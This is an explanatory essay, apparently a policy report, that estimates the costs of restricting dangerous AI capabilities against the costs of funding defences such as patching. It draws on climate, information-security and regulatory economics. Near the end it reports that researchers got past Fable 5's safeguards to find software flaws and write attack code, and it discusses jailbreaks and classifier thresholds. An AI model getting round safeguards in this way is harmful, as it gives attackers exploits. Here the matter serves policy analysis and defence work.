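# Estimating the costs of restricting AI capabilities and of defending against their misuse

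## What are the two cost curves?

Developers and governments can limit the harm people do with a dangerous AI capability in two broad ways. They can keep the capability from some or all users, or they can let people use it and make misuse less damaging. Both cost something, and choosing a sensible mix requires knowing what one more step of each would cost.

Software security is the clearest example. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic could withhold the model, or release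 it and count on software makers to patch their products faster than attackers could break into them. The technology alone did not determine which choice was better, because the same improvements had made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

Anthropic took a middle course. Its *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave the model to a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organisations for defensive work, but not to the public. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company was selling one underlying model as Fable, with safeguards against misuse, for everyone, and as Mythos for organisations that pass a vetting process. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Daybreak, through which security teams can apply for the flaw-finding model that *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces. The practical question is therefore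 how much to restrict and how much to spend on defence.

### Restricting a capability and adapting to it

A restriction is any measure that keeps an AI capability from some or all users, such as blocking requests, vetting users, delaying a release or controlling exports. Downstream defence reduces harm once a capability is in use, through measures such as patching, screening, detection and recovery. Choosing between them is hard when a capability is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. If finding software flaws had no beneficial use, for example, restricting it would cost little beyond enforcement.

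The division comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Capability-modifying measures change what AI systems can do or who can get them. Adaptation reduces the damage while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Both act on a causal chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the rest through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails and get at a company's sensitive files, perhaps those of an arms manufacturer. The company practises avoidance when it makes staff contact details hard to find, defence when it trains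 staff to spot the emails, and remedy when it plants false documents on its servers in advance so that the stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer.

Downstream defence covers all of these, including some measures that look like restrictions. For example, a firm that refuses to synthesise a dangerous DNA sequence withholds a material from a customer, but its screening counts as defence because it leaves the AI capability unchanged.

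Climate policy has the same split, between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation takes 27 per cent of climate finance. Their case for more adaptation in AI rests on costs. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, so more developers can do it, and controlling all of them gets harder. Restrictions also stop good uses along with bad ones. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a disease. By this argument, restriction is costly and becoming more so. That is plausible, but Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework rather than cost estimates, and they make no claim about the merits of the particular adaptive measures in their examples.

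### The cost of one more step

Total cost is what a whole programme costs, and average cost is that total divided by the number of units. Marginal cost is what one more unit adds to the total, given how many there already are. A marginal cost curve plots marginal cost against the amount already in place. Marginal cost is what matters when deciding whether to do a little more or a little less, but published figures seldom include it.

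OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a single automated run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The run also generated patches for them, at a total cost of $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put the average at roughly $1,280 per flaw. These figures don't show what the next flaw would cost. It might cost a few hundred dollars if the system had found only a small share of the kernel's flaws, or many thousands if it had already found the easy ones.

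Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total, or under $20 each on average, and found a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding a flaw must include the failed runs. The marginal cost of a flaw is the cost of a run divided by the chance that the run finds something new. To use made-up odds, at $20 a run the next flaw would cost $400 if that chance were one in twenty, and $4,000 if it fell to one in two hundred. The chance should fall as the search continues, because the team has the model rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws and starts at the top of the list.

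### Finding the cheapest mix

Suppose a government can choose both how strictly to restrict a capability and how much downstream defence to fund. Whatever it chooses, three kinds of loss remain: the harm that still gets through, the benefits that legitimate users lose to the restriction, and the money spent on defence. The best mix of restriction and defence has the lowest total loss.

Write r for the strictness of restriction and d for the level of defence. The sum to minimise is:

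T = H(r, d) + B(r) + D(d, r)

| Term | Meaning | Example for a flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| H(r, d) | Expected harm that remains | Break-ins that succeed despite restriction and patching |
| B(r) | Forgone use: benefits lost when a restriction stops legitimate uses other than defence | A games studio that loses a good debugging tool |
| D(d, r) | Cost of reaching defence level d under restriction r | Computing and staff time for finding and fixing flaws |

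H falls when either r or d rises, B rises with r, and D rises with d. D may also rise with r, because defenders may lose a tool. H, B and D must be in the same unit, such as dollars a year. d must measure the protection achieved, such as the share of serious flaws that vendors fix within a month, and not the money spent, because D already measures the cost.

At the best mix no small change in r or d can lower T. Hold d still and tighten the restriction slightly: T changes by the fall in harm, plus the extra forgone use, plus any change in the cost of defence. Setting the sum of these to zero gives the condition for restriction:

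B′(r) + ∂D/∂r = −∂H/∂r

B′(r) is the rate at which forgone use grows as r rises, and the symbol ∂ marks a change in one quantity while the other stays put. The left side is the marginal cost of restriction. The right side is the harm that the last bit of restriction prevents, with a minus sign because harm goes down. Holding r still and raising d gives the matching condition for defence:

∂D/∂d = −∂H/∂d

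At this point, the last bit of protection costs as much as the harm it prevents, so if the government spent either more or less on defence, the combined cost of defence and harm would rise.

The left sides of these equations are the two cost curves. They have to be considered together, because the right sides depend on both choices. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous when most software is patched, so cheaper patching can justify a looser restriction even if the cost of restricting the model stays the same.

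The cross-effect, ∂D/∂r, is the change in the cost of defence that a restriction causes, and it is easy to count twice. Suppose a hospital's security staff could check its systems with a flaw-finding model for $50,000 a year. The developer withholds the model, so the hospital hires consultants to do the same job for $300,000. The restriction has cost the hospital $250,000, all of which belongs in D because the same level of protection now costs more. An analyst who also enters "value of the model to hospitals" under B counts the $250,000 twice and will recommend too little restriction. B therefore covers only uses outside defence. If the hospital cannot afford the consultants and leaves its systems unchecked, d is lower and the loss is counted as remaining harm in H, still not in B.

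The cross-effect matters in practice. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and took no longer to fix them. Withholding the model from those firms would therefore have made defence harder. But Mosk measured output, not cost, so estimating ∂D/∂r would also require knowing what the same firms would have spent to find as many flaws by other means. In principle, the cross-effect could have the opposite sign for some kinds of defence, since a restriction that keeps attackers away leaves detection teams with fewer alarms to investigate.

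Both conditions hold only where some restriction and some defence are worth having. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a single firm and shows how it can end up spending nothing on defence. The firm deploys an amount α of AI with capability θ, and λ is the size of its losses from a breach. If it already has d units of defence, the next unit prevents losses worth λθα²/(α + d)² and costs 1. The first unit therefore prevents losses worth λθ. When λθ is 1 or less, that unit saves no more than it costs, so the firm buys none. When λθ is larger, the firm buys defence until the next unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens at d = α(√(λθ) − 1). With λθ at 4 it buys one unit of defence for every unit of AI, and with λθ at 9 it buys two. The model assumes that a unit of defence costs 1 however much AI the firm has, so the cross-effect is zero, which is a large omission for a firm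 that uses AI to defend itself.

The conditions also assume that each further step costs more, or prevents less, than the one before. This assumption can fail for restriction. Halving the number of people who hold a copy of a dangerous model achieves little if one of the remaining holders posts it online, whereas closing the last gap may achieve a great deal. A point that satisfies the equations could then be worse than any mix near it, and the real choice would be between a nearly complete restriction and hardly any. Any numerical solution therefore depends on the shape of the curves, a question on which other fields have long experience.

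The formula also leaves out time. Many restrictions only delay when a given group gets a capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) accounts for this in the case of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It gives each actor its own date of acquiring the capability and defines welfare as a discounted flow over time plus a one-off term for irreversible losses. Giving defenders the model first carries a delay cost proportional to the length of their head start. The simpler formula can still be used for one period at a time, but the best r may change from year to year.

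### Why the curves are hard to measure

Defence can be counted in units such as patches, but restriction has no natural unit, because there is no obvious way to convert between a blocked request, a three-month delay and an export licence. The two can be compared by dividing the cost of one more step of each by the harm that step averts. If one more step of restriction prevents a dollar of harm for 40 cents, and one more step of defence does so for 80 cents, both are worth taking, but restriction should come first. At the best mix, both ratios equal one. If harm is measured in lives instead of dollars, the ratios should still equal each other, at the amount society is willing to pay to save a life.

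This requires an estimate of the harm that a restriction averts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to get it. Testers try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests despite a model's safeguards, and the developer records how many answers they get for the time they spend. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time spent, and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Combining these gives the expected harm with and without the safeguards, in deaths or dollars a year, and the difference is the harm averted. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer, and it considers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Much of the input is expert judgement. The result also depends on d, because the same safeguards avert less harm where the targets are already well protected, so a figure for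 "cost per unit of harm averted" applies only to the level of defence assumed in the estimate.

Most of the available figures measure private cost, which differs from social cost. When a developer blocks a legitimate request, it loses at most a fee. The customer loses whatever the answer was worth beyond the fee, and people who would have benefited from the customer's work lose too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* counts privacy, outside scrutiny, competition and local control among the benefits of access, and none of these would appear in a developer's accounts. Reported spending on defence can also differ from its social cost. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits are presumably valued at list price, which may be well above what the computing costs Anthropic. But the sum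 leaves out the hours that engineers at partner firms and open-source maintainers spend checking reports and writing fixes.

We also can't assume that private incentives bring the two into line. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells other firms access to a model. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even without regulation. Competition among the firms generally raises that investment. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, where the harm to others is likely to exceed a company's own costs by the most.

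Forgone benefits leave little or no record. A break-in has a victim and is often investigated, but a project dropped because a model refused to help leaves at most a line in a log. A researcher who heard that the model was unavailable and never applied leaves no record at all. Estimates of forgone use based on complaints and refusals are therefore probably too low. Attacks that a restriction prevented are just as invisible, so the restriction's benefits can be underestimated too.

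It helps to have a comparison group that lacked access to the model for an unrelated reason. Mosk could use Chinese and Russian firms because Anthropic had barred them from all its models before Mythos Preview existed, for reasons unrelated to their software. The barred firms still had other AI tools, including capable Chinese ones, so the comparison measures the value of Mythos Preview over the next best model rather than the value of AI to defenders in general. The first number is more useful for deciding whether to withhold a single model.

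Finally, observed costs apply to the current policy, not to the next step in tightening or loosening it. Results from the first weeks of Project Glasswing show what access was worth to a small set of organisations that Anthropic picked because much of the world's software depends on them. The next fifty would probably have gained less, or at least protected fewer people. Mosk reports that Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organisations in June 2026. Comparing these organisations before and after they joined would in principle give the average value of access to them, which is closer to a marginal figure, but Anthropic did not disclose their names.

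The curves also move while people are measuring them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill) and $125 per million of output. Its successor in November cost $8 and $40, a fall of 68 per cent in seven months for what Anthropic presents as a better model. Token prices are only part of the cost of finding and fixing a flaw, but an estimate of that cost from the spring was probably out of date by the autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Policymakers choosing between restriction and defence therefore have to work with rough estimates of both slopes and revise them often.

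## What have other fields learned from such curves?

In three other fields, estimates that looked precise turned out to depend heavily on one or two assumptions. Climate economists have drawn marginal cost curves since about 1990, and governments have used them to choose policies. Economists of information security have a standard model of how much a firm should spend on defence. Regulators have forecast the cost of new rules for long enough that researchers can compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

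### Ranking measures by cost per tonne

A marginal abatement cost curve shows what it costs to cut greenhouse gas emissions by one more tonne. As Taylor explains in *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (2012), an analyst estimates the cost per tonne avoided of each measure, such as home insulation or wind power, and the total tonnes it could avoid over the period. The analyst draws each measure as a block, with the cost per tonne as its height and the total tonnes as its width, and lines the blocks up from the cheapest on the left to the most expensive on the right. A government that wants to avoid 100 million tonnes finds that point along the curve and adopts every measure to the left of it. The height of the last block adopted is the marginal cost.

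A single chart thus shows a minister which measures to take and in what order, which explains much of its popularity. The consulting firm McKinsey has drawn such curves for more than a dozen countries. But Kesicki and Ekins (2012), in *Marginal abatement cost curves*, urged policymakers to treat them with caution, because curves that estimate each measure's cost separately ignore interactions between measures, include only financial costs and may count the same reduction twice.

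Insulation is a simple example of how measures interact. Insulating an electrically heated house avoids a lot of carbon emissions if the electricity comes from coal, but very little if it comes from wind. Building wind farms therefore narrows the insulation block, so a curve that shows both blocks at full width overstates the emissions they would avoid together.

Hidden costs matter more. Many curves start with blocks below zero, for measures that both cut emissions and save money. If insulation pays for itself within a few years, it is odd that so many people haven't bought it, so it may have costs that the curve omits. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) compared the curve that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, assembled from 43 separate activities with the curves implied by three models of the whole economy. At costs below $50 a tonne, the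 IPCC curve shows a 43 per cent cut in the world's 2030 emissions, while the models show 26 per cent on average. Nearly all of the gap comes from measures that would save money by the IPCC's estimates and cut emissions by 16 per cent. The models leave these out, on the assumption that people would already have taken them. Once Kotchen and colleagues removed the 16 per cent, the two approaches differed by less than two percentage points at costs between $20 and $50 a tonne.

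The IPCC's figures cover only monetary costs, so they may understate the full cost. They leave out some drivers' preference for familiar petrol cars, and the difficulty of raising capital or learning about a new technology. But people and firms sometimes overlook real savings, so the models may instead overstate the cost. Kotchen and colleagues suspect the true cost lies somewhere in between.

Negative costs also make the curve's ranking unreliable. Taylor compares insulating two identical houses, one heated by gas and one by electricity, assuming that the two fuels cost the same. In both houses, insulation saves £15.41 per megawatt-hour of heat saved. It avoids 51.8 kilograms of carbon per megawatt-hour in the gas house and 124.1 in the electric one. Dividing money by carbon gives −£297 a tonne for gas and −£124 for electricity, so the curve puts the gas house first, although insulating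 it saves the same money and less than half as much carbon. Taylor proved that no single score for ranking money-saving measures can meet two modest requirements, and proposed sorting the measures into tiers instead. A measure belongs in the top tier if no other measure beats it on either money or carbon saved while at least matching it on the other.

The curves also leave out time. The European Union had targets of cutting emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 and by 75 per cent by 2050. *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves and the Optimal Timing of Mitigation Measures* (2013) argues that using the cheapest measures first to meet the earlier target can make the later one too expensive to reach. A country that met the 2020 target with efficient gas boilers, for example, might have to replace them before 2050. It may be better to start early on some expensive measures if they could cut emissions a lot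 and take decades to carry out.

### Separating the cost of adapting from the damage that remains

Abatement curves describe only the cost of preventing climate change. Economists long estimated the cost of living with it using models that did not show adaptation separately. DICE, the best-known model of climate and the economy, had a single damage function, based on the assumption that people adapt as well as they can. *AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) split that function into the cost of protection and the damage that remains, to show the trade-off between them.

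Let G be the damage that climate change would do if nobody adapted, and P the fraction of it that adaptation avoids, so that the remaining damage is G(1 − P). De Bruin and colleagues assumed that adaptation costs a share γ₁P^γ₂ of world output, and set γ₁ at 0.115 and γ₂ at 3.60. With these values, avoiding the first 15 per cent of damage costs about 0.01 per cent of output, avoiding 30 per cent costs 0.15 per cent, and avoiding all of it would cost 11.5 per cent. The best P averaged 0.33 over the model's two centuries. In the model, adaptation alone gave higher welfare than cutting emissions alone.

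The evidence behind this cost curve was thin. De Bruin and colleagues tied it to published estimates at only one point, a doubling of carbon dioxide with 2.3 degrees of warming, and the rest of the curve follows from the choice of a power function. For that point, the literature gave only ranges, with adaptation avoiding between 30 and 80 per cent of the damage and protection making up between 7 and 25 per cent of total costs. The fitted values put the best P there at about 0.30, the bottom of the permitted range, which would leave damage equal to 70 per cent of G. At the top of the range, the remaining damage would be 20 per cent of G.

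De Bruin and colleagues report that their model reproduces DICE almost perfectly, but the match is little evidence that they separated protection costs from remaining damage correctly, because DICE supplies only the sum of the two. They also tried a second cost function, which climbs very steeply once P passes 0.3, and the order of the policies stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring. Such estimates can be far off. In an earlier model, PAGE, adaptation cost €0.5 trillion and prevented €17.5 trillion of damage, a return that de Bruin and colleagues dismissed as unrealistic.

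AD-DICE also assumes that cutting emissions does not change the price of protection, so the cross-effect is zero. Partly for this reason, the best path for emissions is nearly the same as in DICE if everyone adapts optimally. A follow-up, *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol), showed that the best path changes when adaptation is not optimal. Too much adaptation can be as bad as too little. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) found that large over-investment can do great harm because the marginal cost rises so sharply.

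### How much should a firm spend on security?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the standard model of security spending. In the model, a firm holds valuable information, such as a customer list. The threat t is the probability that someone attacks it, and λ is the firm's loss if the attack succeeds. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds when the firm spends nothing extra on security. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed and write L for tλ, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL.

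Spending z dollars lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z, v), the breach-probability function. Each extra dollar lowers it further, but by less than the dollar before. The firm's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids, less what it spends:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

This is largest where its slope is zero:

−(∂S/∂z)L = 1

This is the general condition for defence, applied to a single firm.

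Further analysis requires a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. An example from the first family has α = 0.00001, β = 1, L = $400,000 and v = 1, meaning that any attack on the unprotected information would succeed.

| Spending | Expected loss that remains | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
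| $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $266,667 | $316,667 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $133,333 | $333,333 |

The firm's best choice is to spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. If v were 0.5, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the firm should spend $41,421, or 21 per cent of it. If v were 0.25 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by no more than a dollar.

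Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, in both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 per cent (e, the base of natural logarithms, is roughly 2.718). The second family shows where the number comes from, because in it each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the first dollar prevents m dollars of expected loss, the best spending as a share of vL is ln(m)/m. The share is zero when m is 1, because even the first dollar only breaks even. It peaks at 1/e when m equals e, then falls, because very effective security removes most of the risk at little cost. When m is 10, for example, the share is 23 per cent. In the first family the ceiling is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 per cent when β is 1 and approaches 1/e as β grows.

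The two families differ in which information the firm should protect. In the first, the firm should spend at least as much on more vulnerable information as on less vulnerable information. In the second, very vulnerable information costs so much to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With the same α and L as in the table, the firm should then spend only on information with a vulnerability between about 0.1 and 0.7.

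Active Cyber (2026) describes the Gordon-Loeb model, the source of the 37 per cent rule, as a widely applied benchmark for planning security budgets. But the rule does not hold for all breach functions, a question Gordon and Loeb had left open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that satisfy all the original assumptions but for which the best spending is up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. After dropping one condition, on the smoothness of the curve, Willemson could bring the figure as close to 100 per cent as desired. In these examples, each dollar buys almost as much protection as the one before until the risk is nearly gone. Suppose that a firm expects to lose $400,000, and that replacing an old system for $390,000 would remove the danger entirely, while spending half as much would remove only half of it. The firm should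 pay the $390,000, which is 97.5 per cent of the expected loss.

Willemson also points out that nobody had shown that either of the original families matched a real system. The 37 per cent therefore comes from two convenient formulas, and a firm that wants to know its own limit has to measure how breaches fall as spending rises. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model, and they assumed that new security measures have no fixed costs. The model also counts only the firm's own loss, not harm to others.

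### Forecast and actual costs of regulation

Restrictions on AI will often be rules, and somebody will forecast their cost before they take effect. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of what the rules had cost. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

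The sample was whatever rules had both an agency forecast and a detailed later study. An earlier version of the work, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covers 25 rules, most of them from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 per cent of it.

A total cost is a quantity multiplied by a unit cost, and the agencies' larger errors were in the quantities. Their unit costs were often about right, so one should not mark down every official forecast. In the 1999 sample, the EPA set the cost per unit of pollution too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four. OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens cost industry far less than the agency had expected, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues point out that society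 then gets less benefit as well as paying less.

Some rules cost less than expected because people found better ways to comply. Officials estimated that one limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows. Agencies overestimated costs most consistently where a rule set a price or a tradable quota and let firms choose how to respond. They did so for at least seven of the eight such rules in the sample. However, these rules make up a much larger share of the sample than of regulation in general, because economists like to study them.

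In a later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that only a few provided evidence about a rule's total cost. They call the earlier finding of overestimation "largely suggestive". They did establish that for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the EPA had expected.

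The same problems arose in the dispute over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and its main obligations applied to "high-risk" uses of AI. That July, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021) estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, and took the figures behind the estimate from a study for the Commission led by CEPS, a research institute in Brussels.

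In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected to how Mueller had used its figures. CEPS said its study had put compliance at 17 per cent of spending on an AI system, and that Mueller had apparently applied this to all AI investment in Europe. CEPS assumed that only 10 per cent of systems would count as high-risk, which alone would reduce Mueller's €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17 per cent also applied only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements, and most firms would at least be checking that their systems were accurate.

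Mueller held to the estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the two sides disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a company checks its products. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Mueller counted this cost, while Commission staff left it out, arguing that most companies making AI already had such systems. Mueller also said that the main question was what fraction of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk. The total would be about €11 billion if that fraction were 35 per cent, Mueller's figure for the share of the economy in affected sectors. CEPS replied that the law covers particular applications, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions. The two sides therefore used the same unit cost, but their estimates of how much AI the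 law would treat as high-risk differed by a factor of ten.

Later estimates cover different things and don't settle the matter. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) covered only developers of large general-purpose models, under a draft of the law, and estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model. The share is presumably low because much of the cost is fixed and the investment is very large. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* quotes an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association whose members have to comply.

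### What carries over to AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so analysts can add up the tonnes avoided by wind farms and insulation. Restrictions on AI have no such unit, but analysts can still draw curves within one kind of defence, such as one showing the cost of fixing each additional serious flaw in widely used software. A government can use these curves to decide which patches to pay for first, but not whether to pay for patches or restrict a model.

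Attackers, unlike carbon dioxide, also look for the easiest way around a policy, so measures are likely to interact more strongly than in climate policy. Blocking a capability in one model achieves little if a similar model is freely available, and protecting one firm may send attackers to another. Gordon and Loeb assume a fixed threat, which is a reasonable simplification for one firm setting its own budget but not for a government setting policy for all firms.

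The model is still useful for seeing how restriction and defence affect each other. If a restriction halves the threat to the firm in the table, the firm's potential loss falls from $400,000 to $200,000, and its best security spending falls from $100,000 to $41,421. Its spending and remaining loss together fall from $300,000 to about $183,000, so the restriction is worth about $117,000 to the firm. An analyst who forgot that the firm can defend itself would have valued the restriction at $200,000. Estimates of what a restriction achieves should therefore assume sensible defence, as AD-DICE assumes sensible adaptation when it values emission cuts.

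In AD-DICE, adaptation brings most of the benefit until about 2100 and emission cuts only later, because the climate responds slowly. This timing probably does not carry over to AI, where the order may well be reversed. A developer can withhold a model today, but the benefit fades as others catch up, while some defences, such as replacing old hospital equipment, take years. The warning against *cheapest first* is therefore more relevant to AI, since a government that uses the time gained from a temporary restriction only for quick patches may be no better prepared when the restriction stops working.

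The lessons about forecasting apply to AI almost unchanged. A measure whose benefits seem to exceed its costs, such as a free flaw-finding tool that few software maintainers use, probably has an uncounted cost, like the hours they would need to check its reports. Forecasts of a restriction's cost should state separately how many legitimate uses it will stop and what each is worth, because the estimate of how many is likely to be less accurate. If a restriction turns out to cost much less than forecast, it is worth checking whether users adapted to it or got around it.

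## What do users lose when a model blocks legitimate requests?

Classifiers make it possible to estimate how many legitimate uses a restriction stops and what each was worth. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks those it flags as risky. A developer can count the blocks, and can make the classifier stricter or looser without changing the main model.

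### The price of catching one more harmful request

Many classifiers score each request and block those above a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests, but it also produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests wrongly blocked. Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a small error rate can produce far more false positives than harmful requests caught.

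Suppose a million requests include 10 harmful ones. At a loose setting, the classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. At a strict setting, it catches 99 per cent and blocks 1 per cent.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| Strict | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
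| Step from loose to strict | 0.9 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

On average, the strict setting blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, but switching from the loose setting to the strict one blocks another 10,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught.

The marginal figure is the product of two ratios:

harmless blocks per extra catch = (rise in false-positive rate ÷ rise in catch rate) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)

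In the example, the first ratio is 0.1 and the second is about 100,000. A developer can measure the first, which depends on the classifier, by running test questions. The second depends on who is using the model and is much harder to know, because people with harmful aims disguise their requests. If 100 of the million requests were harmful, catching one more of them would mean blocking 1,000 more harmless requests. If only one were harmful, the number would be 100,000.

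Repeating the calculation at many thresholds gives a curve, and multiplying each point by the value of a blocked request gives a marginal cost curve. This curve covers only part of the cost of restriction, since the developer can also restrict access by vetting users or delaying a release. A better classifier would have a lower curve because it would produce fewer false positives at every catch rate.

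The best threshold depends on how the harm of a missed harmful request compares with the cost of a wrong block. If a wrong block costs $1 and stopping a harmful request averts $1 million of expected harm, blocking is worthwhile whenever a request has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The average request in the example has a one-in-100,000 chance, so the developer should block everything except requests that look at least ten times safer than average.

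The $1 million is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that this one answer makes the difference. That chance is small because most plots fail and some people would get the same help elsewhere. The figure used here is based on $1 trillion of damage and a chance of one in a million, but estimates of that chance could easily differ by a factor of 100. If the chance is 100 times lower, the expected damage is $10,000 per harmful request. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one then only breaks even, and the developer should block at most about 1 per cent of requests. People who agree on how well the classifier works can therefore still disagree widely about where to set it.

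Catch rates also matter more than the table shows if people can try again. With ten independent attempts, someone would get at least one past the loose setting 65 per cent of the time, and past the strict setting 10 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that works once can work again. But an attacker who needs help with many steps has to get all of them through.

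### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a few trusted partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. In its launch announcement, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal".

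The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. It also makes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, less useful. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour is likely to be one that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution. The catch rate on ordinary requests doesn't include this second benefit, so testers have to attack the classifier to measure it.

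Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's assessments had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that harmful and beneficial work are often hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

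Users usually still got an answer when a biology request was blocked, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to a less capable model, called a fallback, instead of refusing them. By August the fallback for biology was Claude Opus 5.

According to Anthropic, the alternative to a very broad classifier was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company built a better one. If so, biologists lost nothing compared with a delay, since they could not have used the model for their work during that time either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. But a developer could also have worked on the classifier earlier, and compared with that, biologists lost some use of the model. Anyone estimating forgone use has to state which alternative they assume.

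The cybersecurity classifier offers less support for the wide margin. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. After their report led the US government to force the model off the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, announced on 30 June. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

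Anthropic said the additional blocking prevented little harm. It reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, but others can check the result fairly easily because so many models can reproduce it. The main benefit of the stricter classifier was probably that the government let the model return. That was valuable to Anthropic and its users, but analysts should not count it as harm averted.

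### The August update

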